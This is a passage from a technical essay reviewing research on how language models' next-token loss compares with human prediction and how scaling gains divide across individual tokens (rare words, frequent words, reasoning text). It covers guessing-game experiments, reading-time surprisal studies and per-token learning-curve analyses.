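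The range describes the text, and a person's own loss could fall anywhere within it. A predictor that ranked letters in the player's order and gave each rank a fixed probability would score 1.3. Someone who also knew when to be confident could do better, but the game didn't measure confidence. The 1978 gambling experiment measured it by having people bet on the next letter, and put the human figure at 1.25 bits or more. Branwen's benchmark of 0.7 is close to the best score the game's results allow, and nobody had shown that people could reach it. If the real figure is nearer 1.25, GPT-2, at roughly 0.79, already predicted much better than people. The texts differ, though, and GPT-2 also had to predict capitals and punctuation.

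### Estimates made with models

Mahoney narrowed Shannon's range by playing the guessing game with computer models of known entropy, to see where the true value tends to fall between the bounds. This put the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less. Large language models make the game unnecessary, since their average loss is an upper bound on the entropy.

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, on 925 short stories from Reddit. The loss was 2.56 nats per token, or 3.69 bits. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, in the upper half of Shannon's range.

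Longer context improves prediction more than early estimates suggested. Shannon's results seemed to level off at around 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages. At 100 characters, the loss was within Shannon's bounds, but it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters with no sign of a plateau. On poetry, the loss was higher and did seem to level off. For web text, the guesses of a person who has read only a paragraph are therefore a poor estimate of the lowest achievable loss.

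About half of the decline came from a growing group of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty once it had seen enough text. Scheibner and colleagues did not classify these tokens, which could include both conclusions that follow from earlier paragraphs and surnames repeated from the first page. They also trained their own model, whose loss with short contexts approached its final value early in training, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. This fits Branwen's picture of models learning local patterns first, though a model could learn to use distant text without learning to reason about it.

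### People against models on web text

Before 2022, people usually quoted human perplexity as 12 per word, which would be much better than GPT-3's 20.5. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced that figure to a 2017 study whose participants rated how human sentences sounded but did not predict any words. That study's researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexities of some small models, then got 12 by extending the curve far beyond the data to the rating that human text received.

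Shlegeris and colleagues ran two experiments on OpenWebText. In the first, 60 people used a website to guess the most likely next token in random passages, and saw the correct token after each guess. The participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

| Predictor | Test text | First guess right |
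|---|---|---|
| People | OpenWebText | 29% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | OpenWebText | 56% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million) | The Pile | 48% |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) | The Pile | 55% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | The Pile | 58% |

The Pile is a broad collection of English text, so the last three rows are not strictly comparable with the first two. But on the text the players were given, every player lost to the GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3 has.

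Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain why people did worse than the models, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, after roughly five hours of play, scored only between 26 and 32 percent. Branwen was comparing trained models with people as they are, and five hours of practice is generous for that comparison. The contest would be unfair if the question were who learns faster, because the models had trained on billions of tokens and nobody has trained a person from childhood to guess tokens.

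Having to guess tokens was a more serious handicap, because the players had not studied how the tokenizer splits text. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change came from removing awkward fragments and how much from removing rare names, which tokenizers tend to split. People also lost to GPT-2, but by a smaller margin, in an earlier experiment they cite by Goldstein and colleagues. On a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GPT-2.

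The second experiment was an attempt to measure human loss. People can't write down a probability for every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, so the 54 participants compared two at a time. They read up to 120 tokens of text and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They then estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1 and 99 percent.

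Such comparisons can be converted into a probability. If a person thinks "floor" is half as likely as the real token, "mat", "sofa" is a quarter as likely, and everything else is impossible, their probability for "mat" is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum in the denominator from about ten sampled alternatives per passage, giving more weight to those GPT-2 small was less likely to produce. People also did worse than GPT-2 small on this measure, by well over half a bit per token.

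This result is weaker than the first. It covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the method penalizes people heavily for misjudging how confident to be. Someone who says 99 percent when 90 would be right may still understand the passage. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the method samples so few alternatives that any predictor's loss looks lower than it is. The best reason to believe the ranking is that the first experiment gave the same one without asking for probabilities.

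GPT-2 small out-predicted people even though it could not write a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. The probabilities of those continuations depend on many things that don't affect whether a text makes sense, such as a website's usual phrasing or which of two synonyms is more common. They add that predicting web text sometimes requires very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember.

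### Rare words and names

Reading-time studies give a better idea of which words account for the models' advantage. Psychologists call the loss on a single word its surprisal, and people generally read words with high surprisal more slowly. Until about 2022, models with lower loss were also better at predicting how long readers would spend on each word, but after that they became worse at it than models with higher loss.

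*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicts human reading times. The models came from three families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, and had between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and the other came from tracking the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. Within each family, the smallest model's surprisal fitted the reading times best.

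Reading times predicted from the large models' surprisals were furthest off on names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than predicted. On most of these word groups, the largest model's average surprisal was more than 2 bits below the smallest one's, so it gave the right word over four times the probability. On modal verbs such as "might", the difference was less than 1 bit. Oh and Schuler chose these groups because the predictions were worst there, so the figures don't show how much of the total reduction in loss comes from these words.

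In a follow-up, *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) added a fourth family of models, Pythia, and two more sets of eye-tracking data, one from people reading an Agatha Christie novel. They divided the words in each set into five equal groups by frequency. Large and small models differed much less on common words than on the rarest fifth, where the gap was largest and the models' predictions also fit the reading data worst. The differences between sizes appeared fairly late in training, as the models learned rarer words.

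These results fit the view that scale mostly improves the prediction of names and rare facts, but rare words and factual-detail tokens are different categories. The culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel, for example, is a rare word that a model could predict better by solving the case. Oh and colleagues began to separate the two categories by limiting how much preceding text the Pythia models could see. Cutting the context to 49, 24 or 9 tokens raised the surprisal of rare words more for large models than for small ones, so the large models had been making more use of distant text. Even with nine tokens, the large models still predicted rare words better, which suggests that they also knew more local associations, such as "Presley" after "Elvis".

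A later review, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025), attributes the models' advantage to their long-term and short-term memory. Few readers could complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo" from long-term memory, but a model trained on 15 trillion words very likely can. By comparison, an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. In the short term, a model can look up any earlier word in its context exactly, so it can keep track of the whole cast of a Russian novel. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, unlike people.

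Exact recall of this kind lowers loss without requiring stored facts or much inference, so some of the gain on rare words may not support either side of the dispute. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account preliminary because most of the studies used existing texts and did not control what readers knew or had to remember.

### Do reading times measure prediction?

These results assume that reading times reflect the best prediction a reader could make. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, doubt this. A reader's first look at a word usually lasts less than a quarter of a second, and the brain has to plan the next eye movement before it has fully processed the preceding words. They propose that reading times mostly follow simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one before.

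In their tests, counts of single words and pairs of words correlated with reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. More data did not weaken the correlation for these simple counts, whereas more training weakens it for large models. The Pythia models' surprisals matched reading times best at about the stage of training when they most resembled these simple counts. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) had already put the best fit at about two billion training tokens, which is when the resemblance peaks.

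If Michaelov and Levy are right, a reader may slow down at a name that they could have predicted with a moment's thought. Reading times would then be weak evidence of whether large models know more than people. The guessing experiments don't have this problem, because the players could stop and think.

The reversal may not hold everywhere either. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and compared their surprisal with reading times from three eye-tracking datasets. Larger models fitted reading times better for a detective novel, but the largest models fitted worse than smaller ones for news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. Even the largest of these models is small compared with those in the English studies, so a reversal might still appear for the novel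 with larger models.

This disagreement does not affect the finding that, in the English studies, the difference in surprisal between a small and a large model was largest on rare words. That difference does not depend on how readers behave.

### What the gap to people measured

A model with 125 million parameters, whose writing became incoherent within a paragraph, already predicted web text better than people did. The gap between a model's loss and human loss therefore cannot have measured how much reasoning the model lacked. At the time of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, models probably already had lower loss than people on this kind of text. Passing the human average also wouldn't show that a model understood what people understand. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes a similar point about planning and adds that the models may have predicted better because they had more general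 knowledge.

Supporters of the 2020 argument can reply that an average hides the tokens they care about. Suppose that, over 1,000 tokens, a model beats a person by 1 bit on each of 200 names and stock phrases, and the person beats the model by 5 bits on each of five inference tokens. The model is 175 bits ahead overall, but it gives each inference token only 1/32 of the probability that the person does, so it would fail at almost any argument that depended on all five. This reply is consistent with the value claim, but it means that human loss can no longer serve as the target, because a model that learned to handle those five tokens would have a loss even further below the human's.

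There is a little evidence that people predicted such tokens better than models did. OpenAI put human perplexity at about 1 to 2 on the final words of LAMBADA's passages, where GPT-3 scored 3. That would give people an advantage of 0.6 to 1.6 bits per word. But Shlegeris and colleagues found no source for the human figure and suspected it was an educated guess based on how the test's makers had chosen the passages. They also note that researchers can build tasks by hand on which people predict the next token better than any model of the time, but such tasks don't show how often people out-predict models in ordinary text.

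None of these experiments compared people and models on inference tokens in ordinary text. Shlegeris and colleagues separated whole words from fragments, and the reading-time studies sorted words by frequency and grammar. Oh and Linzen list as an open question whether people use knowledge that models lack when they predict words. Their proposed experiments would test readers' memory for facts and for earlier parts of a text, not their ability to work something out. To test the reply, researchers would have to mark the inference tokens in ordinary passages beforehand, give people time to think about them, and score models of several sizes on the same tokens.

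## Loss curves for single tokens across model sizes

A text's average loss comes from the losses on its tokens, so researchers can split a scaling curve into one curve for each token. They choose a text that the models have not trained on and run many models over it, or many checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in training). Each time, they record the loss on every token. Then they sort the tokens into groups, either by how the loss changes or by some property of the text, such as how common each word is. If group g makes up a fraction f_g of the tokens and its average loss falls by d_g from one model to the next, the total drop is

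$$\Delta L = \sum_g f_g\, d_g$$

A group may therefore account for most of the drop in loss either because its tokens improve a lot or because it contains many tokens.

Measuring the share claim this way would require a group of inference tokens, and none of the main studies has one. They sort each token by the shape of its loss curve, by its frequency, or by how highly the model ranked the right answer, so their results constrain the share claim but don't settle it.

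### Tokens that improve, stall or get worse

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed single tokens through the training of Meta's OPT models. It used six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all with the same tokenizer and training data, so their loss curves are comparable. The test text was 102,350 tokens from old books.

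For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity over the later checkpoints. They classed the token as still being learned if the line sloped clearly downward, as being forgotten if it sloped clearly upward, and as stalled if the perplexity began and ended within 5 percent of its average. About 40 percent of tokens fell into none of these groups because their perplexity fluctuated too much.

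The stalled tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later pieces of split words. Tokens that had stalled after a tenth of training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also stalled in the larger models. Other tokens had stalled in the largest model but were still improving in smaller ones. Xia and colleagues describe stalled tokens as already learned, but their test measures only the slope of the loss curve, so a token that no model could predict would also count as stalled.

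When the 1.3-billion-parameter model was getting worse at predicting a set of tokens, larger models first got worse on the same set and then improved. The researchers suggest that the larger models overfitted at first and later found a better generalization. They looked for features these tokens shared, such as part of speech or position in the text, and found none. They did not label which tokens required inference, so it is unknown whether inference played a part in the improvement.

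The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided when they were plotted against each model's overall perplexity instead of its training compute. A small model and a large one with the same average loss therefore make similar predictions on most tokens, and models of different sizes learn in much the same order. This helps in guessing a strong model's last bits from the gains between smaller models, although the evidence covers only loss levels that models had reached by 2022.

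Xia and colleagues also looked for text that small models predict better than large ones do. They generated it by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the smallest model's and choosing among the tokens that remained. The text was grammatical but made little sense. In one sample, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. This fits Branwen's account, in which models learn grammar early and learn to make sense late. However, making sense depends on knowing facts as well as on inference.

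Some of the gain had little to do with knowledge or reasoning, since larger models also had lower perplexity on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. Such a sequence contains nothing to know or work out, but a model can still detect from the earlier tokens that the text is random and assign less probability to ordinary English. The researchers attribute the result to better adaptation to whatever the context contains.

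On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, accuracy closely followed overall perplexity, regardless of model size. But larger models assigned higher probability to both right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose when the right answers became more probable than the wrong ones, which on some tasks happened only near the end of the curve. Average loss can therefore fall without the model getting better at choosing the right answer.

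### Training only on selected tokens

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, used loss curves for single tokens to decide what a model should learn from. They first continued training TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 test tokens, which fell into four groups.

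| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens improved markedly. The tokens whose loss stayed high throughout made up 11 percent of tokens but must account for a far larger share of the total loss. Lin and colleagues think these tokens are probably noise. Results from one small model can't establish that, because a larger model might predict some of them well.

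Next they trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, some of it generated by GPT models. For each token of the web pages, they calculated the excess loss, which is the loss of the model in training minus that of the reference model. A high excess loss marks a token that the model in training predicts badly but could learn to predict. Selecting tokens this way also filters out noise, which both models predict badly. They still fed the model every token, but trained it only on those with the highest excess loss, 60 percent of them for TinyLlama and 70 percent for Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters. They called the resulting models Rho-1.

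| Percent correct | TinyLlama, all tokens | TinyLlama, selected | Mistral, all tokens | Mistral, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

These are very large gains for ignoring a third of the data, but most of the improvement depended on the curated text. In another experiment, where the reference model learned from the same web pages as the main model, selection raised TinyLlama's average by 3.3 points on the six tests that both experiments share. The increase was 22.6 points when the reference model had learned from curated mathematics. That reference model contained information about what good mathematics problems look like, which guided the choice of tokens for training the main model.

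The experiment still supports a modest form of the value claim. In the Rho-1 runs, lower loss on the selected tokens went with higher scores on GSM8K and MATH, while lower loss on the other tokens did not. Equal reductions in loss can therefore correspond to very different gains on these benchmarks. But the selected tokens were those most closely related to mathematics, and Lin and colleagues did not separate the steps of a calculation from names of theorems and standard notation.

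### Frequency, context and the order of learning

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) studied what makes a model learn one token before another. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, changing the random starting point and the order of the data each time. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the loss on a million tokens at each one.

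After 100 steps of training, 99.8 percent of the models' output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, 87 percent of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn.

Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the point at which its smoothed loss curve had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. They tried to predict this and other features of the curves from simple properties of the text. Token frequency mattered most. Models learned common tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end and were less likely to forget them, though forgetting depended even more on whether the previous four tokens made the token likely.

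The length and familiarity of the context had much smaller effects. Tokens with more text before them had lower final loss, but models learned them later and less stably. This is consistent with distant text being hard to use, but using distant text includes copying a name from earlier in the passage as well as drawing a conclusion. None of the properties in the analysis shows whether a token requires inference.

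Some early ages of acquisition were also misleading, because an age of acquisition doesn't show how far the loss fell. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that seemed to be learned earliest but were very unlikely given the preceding four tokens. On nearly all of them, the models never improved on chance by more than 5 percent. The curves for these tokens dipped slightly at the start and then rose, so the halfway point came early even though the models had learned almost nothing.

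Many tokens had sudden drops or rises in loss that recurred across the five runs. For a typical token, the curves from two runs were closer to each other than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. Because each run shuffled the data differently, the researchers argue that the documents a model had just trained on can't explain the jumps. They infer that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. Branwen's argument depends on some ordering of this kind, but the study doesn't show that models learn reasoning last.

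*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) found similarly uneven curves in OLMo-2, a family of openly published models trained on different amounts of text. The curves for single tokens were often noisy and had no obvious common shape, although power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth law appeared only when the loss was averaged over enough tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to each token to find its learning time. A smooth scaling law is therefore no reason to expect smooth improvement on any particular kind of token, including inference tokens.

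### How far word statistics go

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how much of a model's behaviour simple statistics can explain. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two kinds of network that are not transformers. For each checkpoint, they predicted the log-probability of each test word from three quantities:

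- how common the word is
- how likely it is after the previous four words
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

All the models passed through the same three phases. In the first, their probabilities moved towards word frequencies, and at the peak the three quantities explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation between words. In the second, the models relied less on frequency and more on five-word sequences. In the third, the changes slowed down and the three quantities explained less of the variation, especially for the largest models, though never less than half. The largest models were also starting to do better than the small ones on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

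The unexplained part may also contain longer memorized phrases and facts that a five-word window misses, so it isn't necessarily all reasoning. The explained part can involve inference too, because a word that follows from an argument may also be a common continuation of the last four words.

The choice of test words limits the study further. The researchers took words only from sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which removes nearly all names. They also kept only words that every model's tokenizer treats as a single token, which favours common ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about the names and rare facts that are central to the rival view. The researchers also did not label the remaining words by whether predicting them takes inference.

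### Splitting the loss by rank

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss differently. They group predictions by rank error, the number of tokens the model ranked as more likely than the correct one. A rank error of 0 means the correct token ranked first.

Let p_e be the share of predictions with rank error e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right token in those cases. Let C be the sum of all the Q_e, and q_e = Q_e/C. The loss is then exactly

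$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e \ln\frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose a model makes four predictions. It ranks the right token first in three of them, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and second in the fourth, with a probability of 0.3.

| Rank error | Share p | Geometric mean Q | Q divided by C |
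|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.333 |

Here C is 0.90. The error-entropy is 0.5623 nats, the self-alignment term is 0.0164, and −log C is 0.1054. They add up to 0.6841, which equals the average negative log of the four probabilities. Error-entropy measures how scattered the ranks are. Self-alignment is small because the model's typical probabilities, 0.60 and 0.30, are nearly in proportion to how often the right token ranked first and second. −log C shrinks as the typical probabilities rise.

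Yan and colleagues computed the three terms for 32 models with 14 million to about 70 billion parameters, on samples of Wikipedia, general web pages and computer code. Only error-entropy fell as a power law of model size. Across all the models, a power law explained 86, 90 and 72 percent of the variation in error-entropy on the three kinds of text, but at most 36 percent of the variation in self-alignment and at most 5 percent in confidence. Self-alignment tended to get worse with size. Error-entropy made up nearly 90 percent of the loss in small models, and its share shrank as models grew. The researchers use this shrinking share to explain why the total loss falls more slowly than a power law at large scales.

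A power law fits the ordinary loss almost as well as it fits error-entropy, explaining 84, 87 and 67 percent of the variation in loss, which weakens the case for a new law. Error-entropy also contains noise. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.673 nats per toss, and all of it is error-entropy. This means error-entropy can't keep falling towards zero on real text, so it is not the same as the reducible loss.

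Yan and colleagues regard error-entropy as the part of the loss that best reflects a model's ability to tell right from wrong. It doesn't settle the dispute about the last bits, though, because the method sorts predictions by rank and doesn't separate those that require inference from those that don't. A surname that moves from second place to first counts exactly as much as the conclusion of a proof that does the same.

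### Frequent words, rare words

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) comes closest to dividing up the gain, though its main subject is the tokenizer. When Chung and Kim enlarged a small model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, loss fell on the 2,500 most frequent words and rose on the rarest 20,000. Overall loss still fell slightly, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, and benchmark scores improved. Frequent words make up about three quarters of ordinary text and of the benchmark questions, so the improvement on them outweighed the higher loss on rare words.

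Chung and Kim then compared models of different sizes and concluded that increasing model size also helps mainly with frequent words. This seems to contradict the reading-time studies, in which large and small models differed most on the rarest fifth of words. The published figures allow a rough check.

| | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 1 to 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall loss in nats | 2.51 → 2.26 | 2.35 → 2.12 |
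| Frequent words' share of the loss | about 70% for both | 71% → 72.5% |
| Frequent words' share of the drop | about 70% | about 57% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. For OLMo-2, frequent words contributed 71 percent of the 2.35 nats of loss in the smaller model, or 1.67 nats, and 1.54 nats in the larger one. They therefore account for 0.13 nats of the total fall of 0.23. Because the published shares are rounded, the true proportion could be anywhere from about half to two thirds.

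Chung and Kim are therefore right about the total gain, but the gain per token is larger on the other words. If frequent words make up three quarters of the test text, the loss in OLMo-2 fell by about 0.18 nats per occurrence of a frequent word and 0.39 per occurrence of any other word. In Pythia the figures are closer, at 0.23 and 0.30. Frequent words' share of the loss can grow only if the loss on other words falls faster in proportion, so the growing share doesn't show that frequent words drive the improvement, although Chung and Kim treat it as a sign that they do.

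Another comparison in the same study seems to show the opposite. The larger Pythia model's average loss was 0.46 nats lower than the smaller model's on frequent words, but only 0.06 nats lower on a set of very rare words. These rare words were the last 10,000 entries in a list of 333,333, and each occurs about once in a hundred million words of web text. The rarest fifth of the words in a novel are mostly far more common than that. Both results would hold if larger models gained most on moderately rare words, which a small model learns badly but which occur often enough in the training data for a large model to learn.

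The result is very different between Pythia's 160-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models, where more than four fifths of the drop in loss is outside the frequent words. However, the overall loss fell by 1.81 nats, more than five times what the refitted scaling law predicts for models of those sizes. The small model's score is probably an anomaly, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The steps between the larger models count against the simplest form of the rival view. If at least half of the gain falls on the 2,500 most common words, rare names and obscure facts cannot account for most of it. Models may predict common words better because they have learned a website's usual phrasing, or stored facts, as when a model completes "the Tower of" with "London". Inference may also contribute, since common words such as the pronoun in Branwen's sentence about Janelle can depend on it.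 Chung and Kim did not label words by what it takes to predict them, so inference could account for a small or a large part of the gain in either group of words.

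## When each token is learned: a 2026 experiment

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Pingjie Wang, Peiru Yang and colleagues at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu estimated when a model learns each token of a test text, then examined what the late tokens have in common. They found that the late tokens were mostly rare, as we would expect if scale mostly improves the prediction of names and rare facts. The late tokens also clustered in text that a reader has to think about, which fits the idea that reasoning comes last.

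They carried out more than 110 training runs, varying the length of training, the amount of data and the size of the model.

| What varied | Models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | One design with 290 million parameters, 50 runs | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

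The training and test text came from the same mixture of Chinese, English, mathematics, reasoning data, books, papers and code. To compare amounts of data and model sizes, the researchers tuned the settings for each scale and tracked the lowest losses. They measured model size by computation per token because some models use only part of their parameters on each token.

### One main drop per token

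A token's loss typically starts high and stays there for a while. It then falls over a fairly short stretch of training and levels off. The researchers described this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here a is the position along the axis, such as the number of training steps, and ℓ_i is the loss on token i. The learning time τ_i is the midpoint of the drop in loss, Δ_i is the size of the drop, λ_i is its sharpness, and the remaining term is the loss after the drop.

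Suppose a token's loss starts at 5 nats and ends at 1, with a learning time of 10,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.001 per step. Its loss is 4.93 nats at step 6,000, 3.00 at step 10,000 and 1.07 at step 14,000. Four fifths of the drop happens within about 4,400 steps, so the token adds little to the model's overall improvement before or after that stretch.

The researchers ran the training from three different random starting points, and the loss on a given token fell at about the same time in each run. Chang and colleagues had found similar agreement between runs of a much smaller model. The learning time therefore depends mainly on the token and its context, and only slightly on chance.

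The researchers acknowledge that the sigmoid is a simplification. Real curves are noisy, and some go up because the model forgets. A token that improves in two stages still gets only one learning time. The Xiaohongshu team also reports that the losses of individual tokens don't follow power laws, whereas *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* found that many in OLMo-2 do. A sigmoid and a power law may both fit a noisy curve reasonably well. But a power law has no central drop, so if a token's loss follows one, its learning time would depend partly on when the measurements started and stopped.

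### How steps add up to a smooth curve

In an invented example, 16 tokens each start at a loss of 3 nats and fall abruptly to 1 when the model learns them. It learns half of them between steps 1,000 and 2,000, half of the rest by step 4,000, and so on.

| Training step | Tokens learned | Average loss in nats | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 2.000 | 1.000 |
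| 4,000 | 12 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 8,000 | 14 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| 16,000 | 15 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The loss above the floor halves whenever the training doubles, which is a power law, although no single token's loss follows one. The average would fall in visible steps with 16 tokens but look smooth with a million. Real curves are flatter. With the constants Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, doubling the training data removes only 22 percent of the data term, so a much larger proportion of real tokens must be learned very late.

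Theorists had predicted sums of this kind. In the quantization model, for example, a network learns separate skills from the most common to the rarest. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* proves that many sharp transitions add up to a power law in a simplified learning problem. The Xiaohongshu experiment tested the idea on ordinary training text.

The test used the speed at which the loss falls. Each token contributes a brief pulse of improvement centred on its learning time. If g is the average pulse and p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, which the researchers call the learning-time spectrum, then

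$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau$$

The loss falls fastest where the model is learning the most tokens. The researchers first checked that the fitted sigmoids added up to the measured loss, which they were bound to do if the individual fits were good. They then replaced each token's pulse with the average pulse, keeping only the learning times. The result still closely matched the measured speed along all three axes.

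Using one pulse for every token ignores differences in the size of the drop, so this second match would have failed if late tokens had much larger or smaller drops than early ones. Learning a late token therefore seems to reduce the loss about as much as learning an early one. If so, the share claim depends largely on how many of the late tokens are inference tokens.

### Which tokens come late

The researchers found that, on average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, followed by mathematics and knowledge-oriented data, then explicit reasoning and question answering, and finally code. The model saw all of these mixed together from the start, so the researchers did not impose this order.

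Frequency mattered too. Rare tokens had much later learning times than common ones, with only small fluctuations along the way.

The third comparison was between learning time and how much context a token needs. For each token, the researchers found the shortest stretch of preceding text with which the model reached 90 percent of its full-text performance. Tokens that needed only a few preceding words were learned early, and average learning time rose steadily with the context needed, up to the group that needed more than 256 tokens. Chang and colleagues had instead measured how much text preceded each token, and found only a small effect. The newer measure is better suited to the question because a token late in a document may depend only on the word before it.

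The typical drop was about the same size for each kind of text, ranging from 0.97 to 1.05 times the median for all tokens. Reasoning data therefore differ from web pages mainly in when the drops happen.

Reasoning data is learned after both web text and knowledge-oriented data, which gives some support to the view that reasoning comes last. Tokens that depend on distant text are also learned late, as we would expect if following an argument or a plot is harder than completing a phrase. This order matches Branwen's account.

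Their opponents can point to the rare tokens. Surnames and chemical names are typical examples, and these results are what one would expect if a model spends the later part of its training filling in such details. Some of the other evidence also fits their view. Question answering can test memory, and code is full of function names from particular software libraries, which programmers look up rather than deduce.

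### A late average is not a large share

An average learning time doesn't test the share claim, because it doesn't reflect how many tokens each group contains. In this invented example, a model is partway through training, and the loss on every unlearned token can still fall by 2 nats.

| | General text | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the test set | 900 | 100 |
| Tokens not yet learned | 90 | 30 |
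| Loss still to be removed, in nats | 180 | 60 |
| Share of the loss still to be removed | 75% | 25% |

The model has learned 90 percent of the general text and only 70 percent of the reasoning text, so it learns reasoning text later. Yet three quarters of the remaining reducible loss is in general text. However, reasoning text's share of the reducible loss has grown from 10 percent at the beginning to 25 percent now. If reasoning text keeps lagging, its share will keep growing, and it could make up most of the remaining reducible loss in a much stronger model. Whether that happens depends on the tails of the two distributions, and the averages give little information about those.

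Models also learn individual rare tokens late, but Chung and Kim's figures suggest that common words can still account for most of an improvement in loss.

Many tokens in reasoning data also require no inference. A worked solution to a mathematics problem consists largely of punctuation, symbols copied from the line above, and words such as "therefore" and "we have". Only a few tokens state something that the reader has to work out. Some tokens in general text do require inference, such as the culprit's name when the detective in a novel reveals it. If a third of the unlearned reasoning tokens in the example and one in thirty of the unlearned general tokens require inference, then inference tokens make up 13 of the 120 unlearned tokens, or 11 percent of the remaining loss.

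The similar drop sizes also do not rule out large drops on inference tokens. Each figure is the median for a whole kind of text, and a small group of tokens within it could have drops twice as large without moving the median.

The context measure has a similar weakness, which also affects Scheibner and colleagues' results. A token that takes 300 tokens of context to predict may be the conclusion of an argument or just a repeated name.

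### Difficulty, rarity and exposure

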